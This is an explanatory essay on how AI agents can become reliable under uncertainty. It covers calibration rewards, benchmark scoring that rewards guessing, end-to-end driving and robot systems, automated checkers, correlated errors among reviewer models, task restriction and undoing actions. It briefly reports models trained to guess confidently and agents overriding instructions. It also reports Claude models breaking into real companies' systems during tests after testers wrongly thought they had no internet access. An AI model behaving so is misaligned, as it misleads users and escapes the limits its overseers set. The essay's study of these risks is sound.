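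Training can reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. Ordinary reinforcement learning on questions with known answers gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the model's stated confidence has no effect on its reward. A developer can change this by subtracting a penalty:

reward = outcome − (confidence − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the model's answer has a 60% chance of being right. The average reward is 0.36 if the model states 60%, but only 0.20 if it states 100%, because the penalty for a confident mistake is so large. In general, the average reward is highest when the model states the true probability, p, and that highest value is p². Because p² rises with p, the reward also encourages better answers. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani et al., 2025) proposed a reward of this kind and reported better calibration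 with no loss of accuracy.

Rewarding a model for accurate confidence doesn't ensure good discrimination, which means higher confidence in correct answers than in wrong ones. A model that can't distinguish the two gets the highest expected reward by stating its average success rate every time. Discrimination has also improved less clearly than calibration in current agents. Agents need confidence estimates before they act, and training a model to rate its finished answers may not teach it to stop halfway through a task when it is about to delete the wrong file.

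### Why tests reward guessing

Developers may also be training models to hide their uncertainty. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by OpenAI researchers, argues that models make confident false statements because most tests reward guessing. If a correct answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Optimising a model for such tests will therefore teach it to guess.

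Suppose two models are each given 100 questions and answer the first 70 correctly. On the last 30, one model answers "I don't know" every time, and the other guesses, getting 6 right and 24 wrong. The usual scoring, which counts only correct answers, gives the first model 70 and the second 76, even though the second gave 24 false answers and the first gave none.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine was SWE-bench, which tests whether a coding agent's changes to a program pass a set of checks, so the argument applies to agents as well as chatbots. Giving a model a search tool doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because the model still gains from it when the search finds nothing.

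They propose that each question should state a confidence target, t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t ÷ (1 − t) points. If the model has a probability p of being right, its average score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points. On average, an answer that is 95% likely to be right then scores +0.5, while one that is 80% likely to be right scores −1, so the model should abstain. Under this rule, the cautious model from the example still scores 70, but the guesser scores 76 − 216 = −140.

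The model can do well on such a test without stating a probability, as long as it answers only when it is sure enough for the stated target. Testers can check this by varying the target and measuring how the error rate changes. So the scheme rewards acting sensibly on uncertainty, whether the uncertainty is explicit or remains inside the network.

The paper explains the incentive mathematically but doesn't train models under the new scoring, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Its main analysis also excludes ambiguity in what the user wants, such as when a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model answers about mobile phones. Kalai and colleagues leave such cases to future work, but they are central to how an agent should handle an ambiguous request. If a user with more than one Tuesday flight says "cancel my Tuesday flight", "I don't know" would be the wrong response, and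 a test would have to give credit for asking which one.

Their scheme also gives every error on a question the same penalty, although an agent that deletes a live database does far more harm than one that writes a program with a bug. A tester could set a higher target for actions that can't be undone. With a target of 99.9%, one wrong action would cancel out 999 correct ones. That penalty might fairly reflect the harm, but in a test of a few hundred tasks, an agent's score would depend almost entirely on whether a single rare failure occurred.

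## Can AI agents become reliable by other means?

An agent's uncertainty matters less if something else prevents its mistakes or keeps them from doing harm. Developers can train it on far more experience, check its output automatically, have a second system review its work, or limit the damage a mistake can do.

### Learning at scale

A large network might learn to handle uncertain situations well without anyone designing a belief for it. An *end-to-end* system turns raw sensor data directly into actions, and engineers train all of it together.

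This approach did badly in an early test in real buildings. *Navigating to Objects in the Real World* (Gervet, Chintala and colleagues, 2022) compared three systems on a robot that searched six unfamiliar homes for objects such as a couch or a toilet. One system was an end-to-end network. The other two built a map and planned a route on it. One of these always headed for the nearest unexplored area, and the other used a trained network to decide where to look. Each system made 60 searches.

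| System | Success in simulation | Success in real homes |
|---|---|---|
| Map, nearest unexplored area | 78% | 80% |
| Map, learned choice of where to look | 81% | 90% |
| End-to-end network | 77% | 23% |

The end-to-end network had learned from simulated camera images, which look different from real ones. The other two systems planned from a map, and a map of a simulated home looks much like a map of a real one. The 77% and 23% scores also come from different versions of the network. The version that scored 77% in simulation failed all ten searches in one real home, so Gervet and colleagues ran the full test with another version, which had scored only 48% in simulation.

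The map-based systems stored no probabilities either, so this was not a test of explicit uncertainty. Each 5-centimetre cell of their map held a one or a zero for "obstacle". Five of the best system's six failures came from errors in measuring depth. For example, when the robot approached a doorway at an angle, sensor noise could fill in the opening on the map and cut off the room behind it. That is deterministic pruning, and a map that stored probabilities might have kept the doorway open.

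Newer robot models learn much more from the real world. In November 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence reported that one of its models could fold laundry in real homes and make espresso drinks. It also reported that training on the robots' own attempts and on human corrections had roughly halved the failure rate on some of the hardest tasks. The poor result of 2022 is therefore weak evidence of what end-to-end robots can do now. But the improvement came from more and better experience, and nobody compared the same robot with and without a stored belief.

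The largest trials of end-to-end learning are on public roads. According to Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, Tesla trains one network all the way from sensors to controls, while most of its rivals separate perception, planning and control. Tesla launched its driverless taxi service in three Florida cities in July (Tesla, 2026). Loynds (2026) reports in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* that the company's purpose-built taxi, the Cybercab, had eight crashes in the two months after its launch. That count doesn't show whether Cybercabs are safer or more dangerous than other cars, because it leaves out how far they drove and what caused the crashes. Wayve, a British company that also uses end-to-end learning, began carrying passengers in London with Uber in September. The Irish Times' *Driverless robotaxis try their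 luck on London's narrow streets* (2026) describes a trial of 15 cars, each with a safety driver, so the trial can't yet show how the cars perform alone.

Waymo, whose cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, combines the two approaches. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that the company trains as a whole but that also outputs explicit objects and road features. The model predicts what other road users will do and proposes a path for the car. Waymo doesn't say whether the car stores a probability for each prediction, so it is unclear how much of its uncertainty is explicit. Separate software then checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

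Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at its scale. He gave no failure rates for the systems Waymo had tried, and Axios notes that the standards he recommends favour a company with Waymo's head start. His statement is still some evidence against pure end-to-end systems, because Waymo has the data and computing power to make them work.

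Learning at scale requires many examples with known outcomes. Waymo's software reviews millions of road miles a week, along with tens of billions of simulated miles. An agent that destroys a database once in 100,000 sessions provides very few examples of its worst mistake, so its developers have to invent more.

Uncertainty returns in scenes unlike the training data. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle on a road with otherwise clear lanes. A slower model that interprets images in words can signal that the car should turn round, while the distance sensors show nothing in the way. The software still has to decide how much weight to give the model and the sensors.

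### Checking the result

If a program can recognise a wrong answer, an agent can fail most of the time and still produce reliable output. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours, Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). A program confirmed that every step of the proof followed from the rules of logic, so readers don't need to know how many agents went wrong or how confident they were.

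If each of 10,000 independent attempts has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is more than 99.99%. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is called pass@k. It becomes the right measure when there is a perfect checker, because a failed attempt then wastes only computing time.

The checker has to be nearly perfect, though. If it accepts one bad answer in 10,000, the 10,000 attempts will produce about ten right answers and one wrong one that passes. If the problem is harder, so that only one attempt in 100,000 succeeds, about 91% of the accepted answers will be wrong, even with the same checker. A proof checker comes close to this standard, but most software tests don't.

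Software tests can still support a lot of work. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The old version had about 535,000 lines of code, and one engineer supervising Claude finished the move in 11 days. Work like this suits agents because the old program already defines the right behaviour, so engineers can run both versions on the same input and compare the results.

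Such tests cover only the inputs that someone tries. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave coding agents the specification of a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. They kept the 48 programs that passed all 200 random tests, then ran each on a million more. On average, a program failed 387 of the million. A program with that failure rate still has a 93% chance of passing 200 random tests.

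Checking requires a precise definition of success and time to run the check before anyone relies on the result. People can still be uncertain whether the definition is right. OpenAI's proof shows that the fluid equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In November, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, with a great deal of help from AI, proved the separate statement that this can happen with no outside force. A proof checker can confirm either statement, but a person has to decide which one answers the question. Similarly, when an agent serves a customer, software can confirm that the airline cancelled a flight on Tuesday, but not that the customer meant that flight.

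### A second model as reviewer

Where no exact check exists, a developer can have another model review the agent's work. Suppose the agent fails on 5% of tasks and the reviewer catches 95% of those failures. If the reviewer is equally likely to miss any of them, 5% × 5% = 0.25% of tasks, or one in 400, end in an undetected failure.

Now suppose the reviewer shares the agent's blind spot on a fifth of the failures and always misses those. It still catches 95% of the rest. Undetected failures then make up 5% × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 1.2% of tasks, or about one in 83. Even if the reviewer caught all the other failures, the shared blind spot would leave 1% of tasks with undetected failures.

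Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a general formula for how often two models make the same mistake about a false claim:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which each model accepts false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With rates of 10% and 5%, both models are wrong on 0.5% of false claims if their errors are independent. If ρ is 0.25, about the average Gorbett and colleagues measured for models' written answers, both are wrong on 2.1%. The maximum is 5%, reached when the weaker model accepts every false claim that the stronger one accepts.

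In experiments with 15 open models, a typical pair jointly accepted 13% of the false claims. Reading each model's judgement from its internal activity instead lowered the figure to 9%, but only because those readings were more accurate. The errors remained just as correlated. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation but hardly changed how often both were wrong.

Larger panels have the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how short texts relate to each other, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. Kohli estimated the panel's number of independent votes by dividing the number of models, k, by 1 + (k − 1) × φ, where φ is the average correlation between two models' errors. With φ at 0.39, the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more models with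 the same correlation could not raise that above 2.6.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result for 15 models. Those that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

| Questions | Best single model | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli, first set of sentence pairs | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| Kohli, second set of sentence pairs | 84.2% | 77.7% |
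| Kohli, choosing the likelier explanation | 91.2% | 88.7% |
| Colombian law | 90.5% | 84.3% |

A vote can still help when a developer doesn't know in advance which model is best. People also disagreed about many of Kohli's questions, so some of the models' shared "errors" may be defensible readings. But models also share errors on mathematics problems, which have definite answers. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models all failed on the same 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. The correlations between pairs of models predicted that all 67 would fail on only about 2.3%. Unless some of those 17 problems have faulty answer keys, no vote among the 67 models could get more than 94.8% right.

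Better models may still make the same errors as one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when models are wrong, the more accurate ones tend to agree with each other more often. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecast errors of three leading models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters.

Voting has helped more with code. The missile experiment by Ron and colleagues repeats one from 1986, in which Knight and Leveson found that programs written separately often failed on the same inputs. The agents' programs also did this, with at least two of the 48 failing together on 429 of the million inputs, when about 115 would be expected by chance. Taking a majority vote among groups of three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

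Of the 17,296 possible groups, 11,844 never failed. Given that overall average, the others must have averaged about 416 failures each, slightly more than a typical program working alone. Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. If two of the three programs are based on the same wrong reading of an ambiguous sentence, their wrong output wins the vote.

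*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller benefit across 224 programming problems. A vote among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, less than half the gain it would have achieved if the programs had failed independently.

Redundancy therefore requires reviewers that fail in different cases, but models from different developers often fail in the same ones. A reviewer with separate evidence is probably more useful than another model that reads the same text. The Volvo's standard emergency braking system, which Uber had switched off before the Tempe crash, was a reviewer of this kind.

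Deciding which tasks a person should review also depends on uncertainty. Suppose an agent fails on 5% of tasks, each missed failure costs $1,000, and a $20 review catches 95% of failures. Without reviews, failures cost an average of $50 per task. Reviewing every task lowers the total cost to $22.50 per task. Now suppose the agent's confidence scores show that 80% of tasks have a 1% risk of failure and the other 20% have a 21% risk. Reviewing only the risky tasks lowers the total to $14.10 per task, but failures get through on about 1% of tasks instead of 0.25%. A developer would therefore still review everything if a missed failure were much more expensive. If the scores can't separate risky tasks from safe ones, selective review has no advantage.

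### Limiting the task

A smaller task has fewer hidden facts for an agent to get wrong. Rabanser and colleagues point out that a less capable system can be highly reliable within the range of conditions it is built for. The museum robot Chips, which followed a fixed route past coloured signs, was reliable in this sense.

An airline could do something similar by replacing free text with a form that requires a booking number, so a customer who wants to "cancel my Tuesday flight" has to identify the flight. The airline could also let the agent pay refunds only up to $100, which would limit the loss if the agent gets a fact wrong.

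A restriction needs to be part of the software, because an agent can misread or override an instruction. The people who design the restriction also have to be right about what it blocks. When Claude models broke into real companies' systems during tests, the people who set up the tests wrongly believed the models could not reach the internet.

A restricted agent does less, however, and someone must decide which requests fall within its limits. For example, the form may not cover a customer whose flight the airline has already moved to Wednesday. The agent then has to recognise this and hand the case to a person.

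### Making actions reversible

If an agent can undo an action, it can act on a rough guess and correct any mistake later. Suppose it thinks the customer probably wants to cancel the morning flight, and asking would take $3 of the customer's time. If a wrong cancellation costs $300, the agent should skip the question only when it is more than 99% sure, because a 1% risk loses $3 on average. If the airline will restore the booking for $5, the agent can skip the question when it is more than 40% sure.

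*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets out three requirements for truly undoing an action. The system must have a complete record of the earlier state, the agent must already have permission to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. For example, an agent can delete a message it sent to the wrong customer, but the customer may already have read it.

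Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools that agents can use into five classes, from tools that change nothing to those whose actions can't be undone. About 62% changed nothing. Of the other 203, 115 were in the most severe class, which also includes sending information to outsiders. These ratings are a draft, since an AI-assisted review by one of the researchers agreed with only 75 of the 148 ratings it covered. The researchers also replayed 1,209 recorded agent runs without attacks, under a rule that the agent must ask a person before any action that isn't easy to undo. The agent would have asked about 1.6 times per run, no less often than if it had to ask before every change.

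Restoring an old copy can do damage. If an agent edits a shared document and a colleague then adds a paragraph, restoring the earlier copy erases that paragraph too. Waghmare and Sufi tested a method that merges the two sets of changes. It worked when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but it left overlapping edits for someone else to resolve. So the agent, or the software around it, still has to check what has happened since the original action.

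Some developers plan in advance how to undo an agent's actions. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system called SagaLLM that prepares a compensating action for each step of a task, such as a refund for a payment, and runs these in reverse order if the task fails. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's text record together with its files, and keeps notes on the failed attempt. Restoring the record matters because an agent that still has its old one may keep relying on the guess that caused the mistake. But *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 offered any way to roll back a change, and fewer could undo effects outside the agent's own system. Physical actions often can't be undone at all, a point Thirumalai made to Axios about cars.

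Reversibility also depends on knowing whether an action took place. *UndoBench* (2026) tests agents on 12 tasks in which the connection breaks after a change but before the confirmation arrives. In one, an agent distributes dividends through a bank ledger that can't recognise a repeated request. Retrying may pay someone twice, but not retrying may leave them unpaid. The hidden state here is whether the payment went through. The agent can read the ledger before it retries, much as the robot in the Tiger problem could listen again before opening a door. But if entries take time to appear, a missing entry doesn't prove that the payment failed, so the agent has to judge how long to wait.
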